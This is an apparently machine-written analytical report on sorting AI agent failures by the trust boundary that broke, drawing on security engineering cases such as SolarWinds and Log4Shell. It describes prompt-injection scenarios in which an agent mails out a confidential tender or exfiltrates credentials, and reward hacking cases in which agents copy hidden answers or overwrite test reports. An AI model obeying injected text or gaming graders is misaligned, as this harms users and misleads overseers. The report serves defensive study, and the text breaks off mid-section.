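# Classifying AI failures by the trust boundary that broke

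## What a trust boundary is, and three ways to sort an AI failure

A trust boundary is a place in a computer system where data, authority or an action passes between parts that should not rely on each other equally. Security engineers mark these boundaries on diagrams of their software and check them first for problems. People who sort the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly do so by content or by technique. Content is the harm or forbidden material involved, such as weapons advice or leaked personal data. Technique is how the failure came about, such as through role play or a poisoned document. A boundary-centred scheme sorts failures by which trust boundary did not hold. It is still unclear whether a boundary label helps anyone pick a better repair.

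### A web shop and its boundaries

When a customer types a product name into an online shop's search box, the browser sends the text to the shop's server, which builds a query from it and passes it to a database. The customer controls the browser and can make it send anything, including text that the search box would not normally produce. The shop's staff wrote the server. The database holds every customer's address and order history, and it runs whatever query the server sends.

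Security engineers describe this arrangement in terms of principals, privileges and controls. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which the field still relies on, defines a principal in its glossary as an entity that can hold authorisations. The customer is a principal, and so is the shop's database administrator. A privilege is something a principal may do, such as reading one's own orders or everybody's. A control is any measure that prevents or limits misuse, such as a password, a check on input or a ceiling on refunds.

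A trust domain is a set of components that a design treats under one security policy and one set of assumptions. The shop's trust domains are the browser, the server and the database. A trust boundary is a one-way crossing from one domain to another, where the receiver must decide how far to rely on what passes. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, define the boundary by a change in security assumptions, not by the interface itself. If the shop's staff split the server into two programs with the same rights and rules, they would add an interface but no trust boundary.

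If the server pastes the customer's text straight into the query, a customer can type a fragment of the database's query language, and the database will run it with the server's privileges. Engineers call this SQL injection. The standard repair is to send the query and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the general rule that calls across a trust boundary often need authentication (checking who is asking) and authorisation (checking whether they are allowed to), and that the receiver may have to validate the data or block it.

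Passing a check shows only what the check covers. In the SolarWinds attack, one of 75 security incidents that Kim and colleagues analysed, customers received a software update with a valid signature. The signature did not show that the update was built from the intended source. The shop can fail in the same way without any attack on its software. A request for an order may be well formed and come from a logged-in customer even though the order belongs to someone else.

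Where to draw a trust boundary is partly a matter of judgement. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft security engineers, calls trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of a system diagram. For example, you might trust a mechanic with your car but not a dentist with the spark plugs. The article also describes a disagreement over data that never leaves a trusted zone. A strict theorist would ignore it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail and that the database may turn out to be on another machine. Any scheme that classifies failures by boundary has the same problem, since two analysts can draw different diagrams of one system.

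### Least privilege, the confused deputy and STRIDE

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege explains why boundaries are worth having. Under this principle, every program and user operates with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and gives designers a rationale for where to install what the paper calls "firewalls". A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. In the shop, least privilege would give the search page a database account that can read the product list and nothing else, so a successful SQL injection would expose only that list.

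*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is a well-known account of a misplaced privilege. It describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to anything in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own licence to write over the bills.

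Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but someone with legitimate access might want a file there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. He attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the operator, with no way to keep them apart. He favours capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file then cannot get the compiler to write to it.

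The compiler's code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Someone who filed the accident under "lost billing records" or "user supplied a sensitive file name" would probably have chosen one of the name checks that Hardy rejected. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on AI agent security, still uses "confused deputy" for an agent that misuses a tool.

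Trust boundaries entered everyday engineering through threat modelling, which means methodically reviewing a design for security problems before attackers find them. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* traces the company's documented method to a 1999 internal paper by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, with circles for running code, parallel lines for stored data, arrows for data in motion and rectangles for people and systems outside the designers' control. Microsoft's engineers added a dotted line for the trust boundary, where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. For each element, the analyst then asks which of six threats, whose initials spell STRIDE, could occur there. Hernan and colleagues pair each threat with the property that guards against it.

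| Threat | What it could look like in the shop | Property that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone logs in as another customer | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone alters an order on its way to the server | Integrity |
| Repudiation | A customer places an order and later denies it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | One customer reads another's address | Confidentiality |
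| Denial of service | A flood of requests takes the shop offline | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer acquires an administrator's rights | Authorization |

STRIDE categorises threats by what an attacker achieves, and analysts use the boundary only to decide where to look. Threat modelling also starts from a design and works forward to the attacks it might suffer, whereas classifying a failure starts from the failure and works back to the design. Any success engineers have had with boundaries on diagrams therefore does not necessarily carry over to classifying failures by boundary, and even for STRIDE the experimental evidence needs careful examination.

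The method also has a known weakness. Hernan and colleagues concede that components that are safe individually may not be safe when combined into a larger system. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, mainly criticize STRIDE for examining components one at a time and missing threats that arise from their interaction. Labeling the crossing between two components might work better for these threats, though this is a conjecture.

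### Agents and four ways they fail

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition and offers a working one: a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The system is built around a language model, and the tools are functions the model can call to search files, run code or send email. Software that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness feeds the model its inputs, carries out the tool calls and returns the results.

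Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what it can do to the outside world, for example by cutting off its internet access. During testing and training they also attach a grader, which scores some aspect of the agent's work. A grader can be a short program that runs tests, another model with a list of criteria, or a person.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model that chooses each action from the user's request, the record of earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory. This makes it different from the web shop, whose server can keep commands and customer text in separate channels. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, and its ability to tell them apart depends largely on its training. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat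 SQL injection and attacks on agents as the same old class of bug, in which software acts on untrusted input.

Four kinds of failure recur in the literature on these systems.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its provider's rules forbid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as bypassing safeguards to obtain harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. This common definition mixes a technique, bypassing safeguards, with a kind of content.

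Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model encounters while working and treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the third party as neither the user nor the AI. Some authors also count instructions typed by the user, which Siu and colleagues criticise because it can classify a legitimate request as an attack.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an agent scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test by finding the expected answers and copying them. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools.

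An agent escape occurs when an agent reaches systems outside the environment it was meant to stay in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites an incident report in which Anthropic described pre-release models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. In some of those tests a third party had misconfigured the environment, and in others the internet connection was intentional.

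The attacker is the user in a jailbreak and an outsider in a prompt injection. Reward hacking and escapes don't need an attacker. Classic security engineering starts from an adversary, so its vocabulary may not fit an agent that exploits its own grader while pursuing the task its developers set. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) still uses that vocabulary, describing its "threat model" as an agent that stumbles on a weakness in a parser or a benchmark script through normal exploration.

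### One email, three labels

Suppose a construction firm gives its staff an office assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read an employee's mailbox, search the firm's files and send mail. An employee asks it to summarize new messages. One message is a note about a late delivery from someone posing as a furniture supplier. Below the signature, the sender has added a line telling automated assistants to complete the delivery record by replying with the firm's latest tender attached. The assistant finds the tender, a confidential bid for a hospital contract, and emails it to the sender.

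The case is invented, but it resembles real ones. In a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI warned that a malicious email could get an agent to forward tax documents to an attacker. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing.

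**By content**, this is a leak of confidential business information. An engineer who starts from that label will try to catch such information on its way out, perhaps with a filter that scans outgoing mail for tenders, or by training the model to be reluctant to attach them. The filter might well have stopped this message. But it would also stop an employee from sending the same tender to the hospital on deadline day, and it would do nothing about a second email written to make the assistant delete a folder. Siu and colleagues note more generally that the same action can be legitimate or a breach, depending on whose instruction led to it.

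**By technique**, it is a prompt injection disguised as office routine. The natural fixes are to filter incoming mail and train more on examples of injected text, and both help against attacks that resemble earlier ones. OpenAI reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. The most effective attacks now look like social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, and detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

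**Sorting by boundary** places the failure where outside content reaches the agent, one of eight crossings in the scheme used here. A stranger's words entered the assistant's working text, and the assistant treated them as the employee's own request. The engineer now has to decide what a stranger's words should be able to make the assistant do. The harness could withhold the file-search and send tools while the assistant is only summarising mail, which is least privilege applied to a single task. Or it could hold any message to an unfamiliar address until the employee has seen and approved the recipient and the attachment. OpenAI has built something close to the second option. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

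Both controls are attractive because they don't depend on recognising the attack. But withholding the send tool rules out requests such as "read my mail and answer the routine ones", and an employee who gets thirty confirmation requests a day will soon stop reading them.

The example makes the boundary label look more useful than it is, in two respects. First, the same event could also fit the boundary between the agent and its mail tool, because the tool sent a private file to a stranger with no check beyond the model's request. Without a rule for choosing between the boundaries, two engineers could classify the same incident differently. Second, OpenAI's engineers arrived at their confirmation step while calling the problem by its technique name. Capable engineers can look past a label, so any advantage of a boundary-centred scheme is likely to be largest when people rely on the label because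 they are in a hurry or don't work closely with the system.

### What would count as an improvement

A classification that serves one purpose well may not serve others well. Content labels suit counting incidents from news reports, because outsiders can apply them and journalists usually describe the harm. They also suit communication with the public. Technique labels work better for detection, because a detector has to match something in the input. Here the purpose is choosing a fix, so the question is whether people who label an AI failure by the trust boundary that broke choose better controls than people who have the same facts but label it by content or technique.

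"Better" could mean that they choose the right control more often, choose it sooner, or spend less effort on useless controls. A control is right if it stops the failure and its close variants without preventing more legitimate use than the system's owner will accept. In the email case, a close variant would be the same trick with different wording or a different file.

The condition about the same facts matters because naming the boundary takes more investigation than naming the content of the leak. An engineer can name the content from the leaked file alone, but naming the boundary requires knowing what the assistant could read, which tools it had and whether anyone approved the message. If engineers with boundary labels did choose better, the extra investigation might be the reason. A defender of the scheme can fairly reply that making people investigate is the benefit, but a plain checklist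 might do that just as well.

Shostack proposes judging methods of this kind by which existing processes they would improve and how much training and time they would take. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he declined to claim that they were and said that approaches are only more or less useful. He also observed that many engineers are frustrated when someone tells them of a problem without offering a way to fix it, which is a reason to judge a label by the repair it leads to.

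No published trial appears to have tested this question directly with people who handle AI failures. The nearest substitute is to take documented failures, write down the fix that each kind of label would suggest, and compare it with the fix the developers applied and what is known of its effect. Such a mitigation comparison is prone to hindsight bias, because whoever makes it already knows which fix worked and can adjust the boundary label to match. Cases where the boundary label points to a fix that failed, or to no fix, therefore deserve more weight than cases where it points to the fix that worked.

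## How to classify a failure by the boundary that broke

An engineer could classify the leak of the hospital tender under the boundary between the stranger's email and the assistant, or under the one between the assistant and its mail tool. A classification scheme needs an exact definition of a boundary failure, and a rule for choosing one boundary when several are involved, to settle such cases. Kim and colleagues provide most of the definition and most of the rule, but they worked on conventional software, and agents need a different list of boundaries.

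### Checks that pass and still aren't enough

Kim and colleagues write D for a trust domain and A for an artifact, meaning anything that moves between domains, such as a message, a login token or a software package. A trust boundary from domain Dᵢ to domain Dⱼ exists when the two are distinct and the design allows at least one artifact to pass from Dᵢ to Dⱼ, so a difference in policy alone does not create a boundary. The boundary from Dⱼ to Dᵢ is separate, with its own artifacts, checks and requirements.

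When an artifact arrives, the receiving domain checks it. Φ(A) stands for the assertions that a pass establishes, and Rⱼ(A) for the requirements that A must meet if the receiver is to process it safely. A "semantic gap" exists when the artifact passes the check and

Φ(A) ⊭ Rⱼ(A)

The symbol means "does not entail". Everything the check established can be true while something the receiver needs is false. In the web shop example, the request was well-formed and came from a logged-in customer, but it was for another customer's order.

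Kim and colleagues define checks broadly enough to include cryptographic ones. A valid signature on a software package shows that nobody has altered it since someone with the right key signed it, but not that the signer deserves trust or that the code is safe to run.

They sort the gaps into four dimensions by what the receiver still lacks after the check, and pair each dimension with a kind of control.

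| Dimension | A pass can establish that | The receiver also needs to know that | Typical control | Incidents (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A credential is valid | The right person or program is using it | Tie the credential to a device or session | 64 |
| Spatial | An address or file path is well formed | It leads only where the designers intended | Restrict what the artifact can reach | 62 |
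| Temporal | Something was true at the time of the check | It is still true at the time of use | Shorten the time between check and use | 40 |
| Interpretation | The input has the expected structure | Processing it causes only the intended behaviour | Verify how the artifact was made, or restrict what it can do | 59 |

The counts come from their study of security incidents from 2014 to 2025 with public evidence of real exploitation. They started with 81 candidates and excluded six in which the first check was absent or broken. These six involved memory errors, injection through unsanitized input, or mistakes in cryptographic code. For the remaining 75, they traced the attacker's path and recorded what crossed each boundary. They assigned a dimension only where the public record supported three facts: the artifact crossed, the receiver accepted it after a check passed, and the attack depended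 on a property the check had not established.

Because Kim and colleagues selected incidents in which a check had passed, we can't use their study to estimate how common semantic gaps are among security failures generally. The dimensions also do little to distinguish incidents. Five incidents have one label, 14 have two, and the other 56 have three or four, for an average of exactly three. The dimensions probably work better as questions to ask about a single boundary than as categories for incidents.

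The exclusion rule is also not clear-cut. The 75 incidents include an SQL injection in the file-transfer product MOVEit and a command injection in the code-hosting product Bitbucket, and Kim and colleagues mention "pre-authentication memory corruption" among the cases without an identity label. These resemble the cases they excluded. An earlier check may have passed in each, but an analyst who looks hard enough can nearly always find such a check.

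A scheme for AI failures has to cover absent and broken checks, so this one records how each check failed. A check can be missing, faulty or insufficient. A faulty check has a bug, a wrong setting or an omission its designers didn't intend. An insufficient check worked as designed but didn't establish what the receiver needed, and only this kind is a semantic gap in Kim and colleagues' sense. The distinction matters because it changes the repair. Engineers can add a missing check and correct a faulty one, but making an insufficient check stricter achieves nothing if it examines the wrong property.

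### Log4Shell and SolarWinds

Log4Shell was a 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used software library for logging events. An attacker sent a server specially written text, for example in the header of a web request, and the server logged it. The text was accepted because it was a valid log message. But the server's security also depended on logged text being treated only as data, and Log4j treated part of it as an instruction to look something up at an address the attacker had chosen. Kim and colleagues find an interpretation gap where the text entered the logger and a spatial gap where the lookup request left the server, since the address was well formed but led to the attacker's machine. Someone who saw only the outgoing request might block that address without fixing the logger, which would still carry out instructions in text sent by outsiders.

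Kim and colleagues rank each gap to avoid repairs in the wrong place. A gap is P1 if it starts at the boundary under review and violates the main property the receiver needs there. It is P2 if it only contributes to a P1 gap or worsens the consequences. It is P3 if it appears at this boundary but started at an earlier one. The analyst traces a P3 gap back to the boundary where it first appears as P1 and places the control there.

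Kim and colleagues' full worked example is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Attackers entered the company's build environment, where source code becomes a finished program, and inserted a backdoor into updates released between March and June 2020. About 18,000 organisations installed them. Kim and colleagues reconstruct four boundaries.

| Crossing | What the checks established | What the receiver also needed | Where the main gap began |
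|---|---|---|---|
| Outside network to build server | The login and session were valid | The user was an authorised developer | At this crossing (P1) |
| Build server to distribution server | The program compiled and had a valid signature | The program matched the intended source code | At this crossing (P1) |
| Distribution server to customer | The update came through the official channel, correctly signed and unaltered | The update did only what SolarWinds intended | At the build server's output (P3) |
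| Customer to attacker's server | The traffic followed internet protocols | The destination was legitimate for Orion | At this crossing (P1) |

The attackers' tool on the build server waited for a build to start, then swapped source files just before compilation. It also ran consistency checks so that the swap wouldn't cause an error. The compiler produced a working program from the altered source, and SolarWinds' own process signed it.

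A stronger signature check, such as a longer key or a second verification by the customer, would not have helped, because SolarWinds's signature was genuine. Customers lacked evidence of how the file was built. One way to get it is source-to-binary attestation, a verifiable record that links the finished program to its source through each build step. Another is a reproducible build, in which someone else independently compiles the same source and compares the results. A rebuild from the intended source would not have matched the file that SolarWinds shipped.

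The gap originates at the build server's output because no earlier boundary could have checked a program that didn't exist yet. The customer's check came later but repeated the same test on the same file. The outgoing traffic is a separate problem, since even a clean build doesn't establish which servers Orion should contact. The backdoor also lay dormant for 12 to 14 days. Kim and colleagues rank this delay as P2 because it would have gained the attackers nothing if the customer's network had checked where the traffic was going.

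Kim and colleagues also ran a STRIDE analysis on the same reconstruction and found tampering at the build output and at the customer, which led them to code signing. They call this result correct, but SolarWinds already signed its code. Using their own method, they also observed that the customer's check inherited its weakness from the build, so one control could close both gaps.

This example shows clearly how the tracing rule works, but it is weak evidence that the rule would have prevented the attack. SolarWinds has not published the design of its build process, so Kim and colleagues worked from post-incident reports. They argue that their boundary record points to the build output even without details specific to this attack. They may be right, but an architect filling in the same record in 2019 would have had many other unproven properties to worry about.

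### Eight boundaries in an agent

For agents, the scheme starts from seven boundaries that Chen and colleagues identify. The user–agent boundary is where the agent receives a person's request, which may be ambiguous or incomplete. The content–agent boundary is where the agent takes in web pages, documents and tool results. The planning–execution boundary is where the model's proposed steps become real operations. The agent–tool boundary is where a tool receives a call and may do more than its description suggests. The runtime–host boundary separates the process or sandbox in which tools run from the underlying machine, including its files, network and credentials. The memory–later session boundary is where the agent retrieves stored notes in a later conversation. The supply chain–organization boundary covers plugins and other components from outside developers.

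Chen and colleagues mostly draw these boundaries as two-way interfaces, whereas Kim and colleagues treat each direction separately. Direction is worth recording because it identifies which party relied on too little evidence. A user who tricks an agent and an agent that misleads its user both involve the user–agent boundary, but that party is the agent in the first case and the user in the second.

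Other researchers divide the same systems differently. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, names a different set of seven boundaries. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study in which only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that an attacker had compromised their AI agent, defines three boundaries by what a user takes for granted: that the agent works from authentic information (perception), that it keeps track of its context accurately (memory), and that its tools carry out actions faithfully (action).

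| Boundary used here | What the receiver needs to establish | Nearest in Truong-Le and colleagues | Nearest in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User–agent | The request is one this user may make | None | None |
| Content–agent | Any instruction in the text comes from someone entitled to give it | External content to context; retrieval to agent | Perception |
| Planning–execution | The proposed action serves the user's task | None | Action, in part |
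| Agent–tool | The call stays within what this task permits | Agent to tool | Action |
| Runtime–host | The running code stays within its allotted resources | Agent to runtime | None |
| Memory–later session | The stored note has a trustworthy origin and still holds | Memory to session | Memory |
| Supply chain–organization | The component does only what its publisher describes | Registry to developer | None |
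| Agent–grader | The result came from doing the task | None | None |

Much of the difference comes from purpose. Truong-Le and colleagues study attacks that reach an agent's actions, so they exclude attacks that produce only an undesirable text response. Li and colleagues study deception of the user, so for them a stolen file or a corrupted tool matters only if the user relies on the result. Chen and colleagues also exclude jailbreak studies without tool use, because these studies don't test the boundaries they care about. Filing an ordinary chatbot jailbreak under the user–agent boundary therefore applies their list to a system they didn't build it for.

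Truong-Le and colleagues include an agent–agent boundary, which has no row in the table. The scheme used here divides those cases by authority. If the sending agent is entitled to assign tasks to the receiving agent, as a supervising agent might be, its message counts as user–agent. Otherwise the message counts as outside content. This keeps the list short, but anyone studying large groups of agents would probably want a separate category.

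This report adds the last row, which is in none of the lists compared, because some failures fit none of the other seven boundaries. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure in SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software. The agent's repair can include a file that overwrites the reported outcome of each test, so that correct tests produce false reports. The user made a legitimate request, no stranger's text was involved, no tool exceeded its permissions, and the code stayed inside its sandbox. The failure occurred because the grader relied on a report that the agent's code could alter.

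Houlamy and colleagues treat the agent, the environment that runs the tests and the grader that decides the score as separate parts with separate privileges. They find that in most evaluation frameworks the grader still trusts results from an environment the agent's code controls. Earlier in 2026, *RewardHackingAgents* compared four "trust regimes", which differ in whether an agent may edit the evaluation code and whether it may read the test files during training. Both treat grading as a place where one part of a system relies on another, as the definition of a trust boundary requires. Direction matters here too, because a forged result passes from agent to grader while leaked answers pass the other way.

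*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes reward hacking as a failure somewhere on the path from what an agent can see or change to its final score. It groups two failures together only if both violate the same boundary condition and need the same evidence and the same repair. That is a sensible test for any category in a scheme meant to guide repairs. The agent–grader category passes it because tightening the sandbox around an agent doesn't help if the grader reads its results from inside the sandbox.

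### Coding a failure, step by step

The procedure has five steps.

1. List the crossings in the order in which they happened. For each, note the direction, what passed, what check the receiver made, and what the receiver went on to rely on.
2. State each missing assurance in one sentence, and find the first boundary at which someone could have checked it. That is the originating boundary. Mark the same gap at any later boundary as propagated.
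3. Record whether the check at the originating boundary was missing, faulty or insufficient.
4. Record the enforcer, which is either ordinary software or the model's own training and instructions. If there was no check, write "none".
5. Run the mitigation comparison.

A crossing belongs on the list only if the failure depended on it. In one theorem-proving test that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent tried to edit some stored build files, gave up, and then cheated another way. The abandoned edit never reached the grader, so it didn't cause the false score.

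In step 4, it is hard to tell a faulty check from an insufficient one when the enforcer is the model. Software that limits a tool to one folder applies the same rule each time, and an engineer can read the rule. A model's training only makes some responses more likely than others, and there is no exact specification to compare its behaviour with. For a model, "insufficient" is the safer entry unless the record shows a specific mistake, such as leaving out a safety instruction.

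Chen and colleagues provide a scenario to practise on. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and update a project's documentation. One report contains hidden instructions. The agent, which has all of the developer's file and network permissions, reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them out through a web tool. Nobody notices for days, because the logs show only ordinary tool calls.

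Nothing reliably established that the instruction to read the credentials came from the developer, or that the file was inside the project. The surrounding software could first have checked the instruction's source at the content–agent boundary, where the report's text could still be distinguished from other text. The model enforced that boundary, but its check was insufficient. The failure to confirm the file's location originated at the agent–tool boundary, which had no check. Planning–execution is a plausible alternative for this second gap, and these two boundaries are the hardest to tell apart. A workable rule is to choose agent–tool when the tool had more reach than the task needed, and planning–execution when the tool's reach was appropriate but the proposed action didn't serve the task.

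In the office assistant case, the missing assurance was that the employee had asked for the tender to go out, and it could first have been checked at content–agent. By the time the mail tool received the call, the request looked like any other from the assistant, so the gap at agent–tool was propagated. Agent–tool may also need a repair. Kim and colleagues add to their tracing rule that the next boundary needs its own control if the control at the origin doesn't remove the unverified assertion before the artifact gets there. That condition will often apply when the enforcer at the origin is a model's training, which justifies asking the employee to confirm before the mail goes out.

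The three classifications of the GitHub scenario suggest different mitigations. The content label, "leaked credentials", suggests scanning outgoing traffic for keys. The technique label is "indirect prompt injection", and Chen and colleagues list prompt hardening, input filtering and further training on attacks as the natural responses to it. The boundary record suggests confining the file tool to the project folder. Because the scenario is invented, there is no applied repair to compare these mitigations with.

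Chen and colleagues' reading of the scenario poses a problem for a boundary-centred scheme. They use it to show that their classification leads to better repairs than a conventional one. But the conventional diagnosis, as they word it, already names a boundary. It describes an indirect prompt injection "at the Content-Agent boundary", and it still leads to filters and training, the weaker repairs. They reach the stronger repairs by asking what the developers neglected when specifying, deploying and operating the system. A coder who stopped at the first boundary would end up with the weaker repairs too, so most of the benefit has to come from looking for every missing assurance in step 2.

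They also find two faults that the procedure leaves out. Nobody had verified where the tool server came from, but nothing in the scenario suggests that it misbehaved, and a verified server would presumably have sent the same request. The logs also didn't show that the outgoing message was linked to the file the system had read. Better logs would have allowed people to stop the leak much sooner, but poor logging is not a crossing, so the scheme doesn't classify it.

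Hindsight bias remains a weakness of the comparison. Someone who hasn't seen the repair can write the three suggestions, or the suggestions can come from a list fixed in advance, such as Kim and colleagues' pairing of dimensions with controls. Both precautions reduce the bias but don't remove it, because the repairs for well-known incidents are also well known.

The other weakness is that the applied repair may not be the best one. A company under pressure may choose whatever it can ship that week, or block only the example that someone reported. So if a label matches the applied repair, that is only weak evidence that the label is right. It is more informative to know whether the failure or a close variant came back after the repair, but companies don't always publish that.

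### Who draws the boundaries

One possible objection is that the person classifying a failure also draws the boundaries, and does so afterwards. The published lists, which divide failures differently, give this objection some support. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, has only three boundaries: model, context and execution. Its context boundary includes user prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory, which the scheme here puts under three headings. *Agent-Fence* (2026) has 14 classes of trust-boundary violation, but names many of them by technique, such as retrieval poisoning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) puts reward hacking under the human–agent and agent–environment boundaries because it has no boundary for a grader.

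The best way to keep an analyst from inventing a convenient boundary is to fix the list of boundaries before looking at any failures, and to take the crossings from design documents that predate the incident where these exist. The analyst can still choose the wrong boundary from the list, and the available evidence on how much choice this leaves is not very encouraging.

Truong-Le and colleagues had two people code the same sources independently. The coders agreed on the mechanism of an attack in 79% of 159 matched cases, with a kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They agreed on where in the system a safeguard is enforced in only 41% of 154 cases, with a kappa of 0.37. This is the closest available measurement of agreement on where a failure occurred, though locating a safeguard is a different task. The results suggest that people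 agree more easily on how an attack works than on where a defence sits. Even the 79% figure overstates the method's reliability, because it covers only attacks that both coders recorded, and they shared only 164 of 367 distinct attack records. Chen and colleagues can't report agreement, since a single analyst coded their 50 papers.

Careful coders would disagree about some cases even with a fixed list. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent asked to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers, submitted groupings copied from them and received full marks. They conclude that no structural boundary was breached, because a correct file had reached the grader by the authorised route. Under the definitions used here, the grader's check was insufficient, since a correct answer doesn't show that the agent worked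 it out from the data supplied. But another coder could say the failure began at the download, where a network rule might have stopped it. The definition of a semantic gap is so broad that almost any failure fits it, which makes it useful for describing failures but nearly impossible to refute.

Another objection is that most serious incidents cross several boundaries, so a single label misleads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one attack may cross several in sequence. The tracing rule partly answers this by separating the boundary where a gap began from those that inherited it. But it finds one origin for each missing assurance, so an incident can have several origins, and SolarWinds had three. An analyst who needs one label per incident, for example to count incidents, can use the earliest origin. For SolarWinds that would be the attackers' login, but this label would hide the build-output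 gap, which Kim and colleagues consider the central point of the case. When choosing repairs, it is better to keep all the origins.

Even a complete set of boundary labels doesn't record what the failure did. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments that both involve messages between agents. The attacker redirects the agents' behaviour in one and extracts private information in the other. They warn that a boundary label alone would obscure that difference, so they also record the affected component and the violated security property. A failure can likewise have both a boundary label and a content label, and anyone deciding which of two failures to repair first will need both.

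Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on good design documents and knowledge of the system, and that different security architects may identify different gaps at the same boundary or rank them differently. Their case study is retrospective and doesn't measure any effect on a live design process. They leave to future work whether the method helps architects notice flaws earlier or choose better controls.

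## Experiments on whether a classification scheme improves security work

In a seminar report, Shostack, Smith and colleagues wrote that there is little data on how much the principles and methods of security design improve finished systems, so companies struggle to tell which practices are worth the money. Most of the existing experiments gave students conventional software to work on, but they are still the best available guide to how a label, a list or a diagram affects the work of the person using it.

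### Catalogues of fixes

A security pattern is a written-up solution to a common security problem, such as sending every request through a single guarded entry point. Researchers have proposed adding annotations to pattern catalogues so that designers can find the right pattern more easily. In *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012), Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen tested this on 90 master's students, who used patterns to harden a software architecture in several design tasks. The annotations reduced the number of alternatives the students had to consider but didn't make them choose any faster.

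Engineers can use a failure label much as they would use those annotations, to decide which fixes to look at first. The experiment supports the modest claim that organising fixes narrows the search, but this helps only if the right fix is still on the list. In the office assistant case, the label "prompt injection" points engineers to filters and further training, and they could easily miss the step that asks the employee to confirm.

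*Do security patterns really help designers?* (2015), by the same researchers, compared 32 teams of master's students designing a realistically sized banking system, some with security patterns and some without. The study detected no difference in the security of the designs or the productivity of the teams. The teams still preferred having the patterns, so engineers may like a scheme without working any better with it.

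*Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns* (Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues, 2016) compared patterns with tactics, which are broader design strategies. Forty undergraduates analysed and modified the design of a tsunami alert system. On a scale from 1 to 5, their threat mitigation averaged 3.0 with patterns and 1.9 with tactics, a statistically significant difference. Threat mitigation is close to the outcome that matters here because it concerns repair as well as diagnosis.

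But earlier results with professionals were the opposite. Pedraza-García and colleagues suspect that novices gain more from detailed advice than from high-level concepts. If so, a trial on students could favour the wrong scheme for working engineers. The experiment also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of sorting, since patterns and tactics differ in how much detail they give. A boundary-centred scheme with a table of controls, like Kim and colleagues' pairing of dimensions with controls, could outperform a technique label alone just because of the table.

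*Evaluation of the pattern-based method for secure development* (2012) reports a more favourable result for patterns. People who used the pattern-based method to specify a database's security finished sooner than those who used SQL, the standard database language, and found their method clearer. The study compared a whole method with a programming language, so it is hard to say how much the patterns contributed.

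### Checking parts or checking crossings

Microsoft's STRIDE method has two variants. In STRIDE per element, the analyst takes one part of a system diagram at a time, such as a sensor or a database, and looks up which threats apply to that type of part. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst takes one exchange at a time, such as a sensor sending data to a gateway. STRIDE per interaction is the closest method in these experiments to a boundary-first one, but it isn't very close. It covers every exchange, including those that don't cross a trust boundary, and both variants use diagrams with trust boundaries marked.

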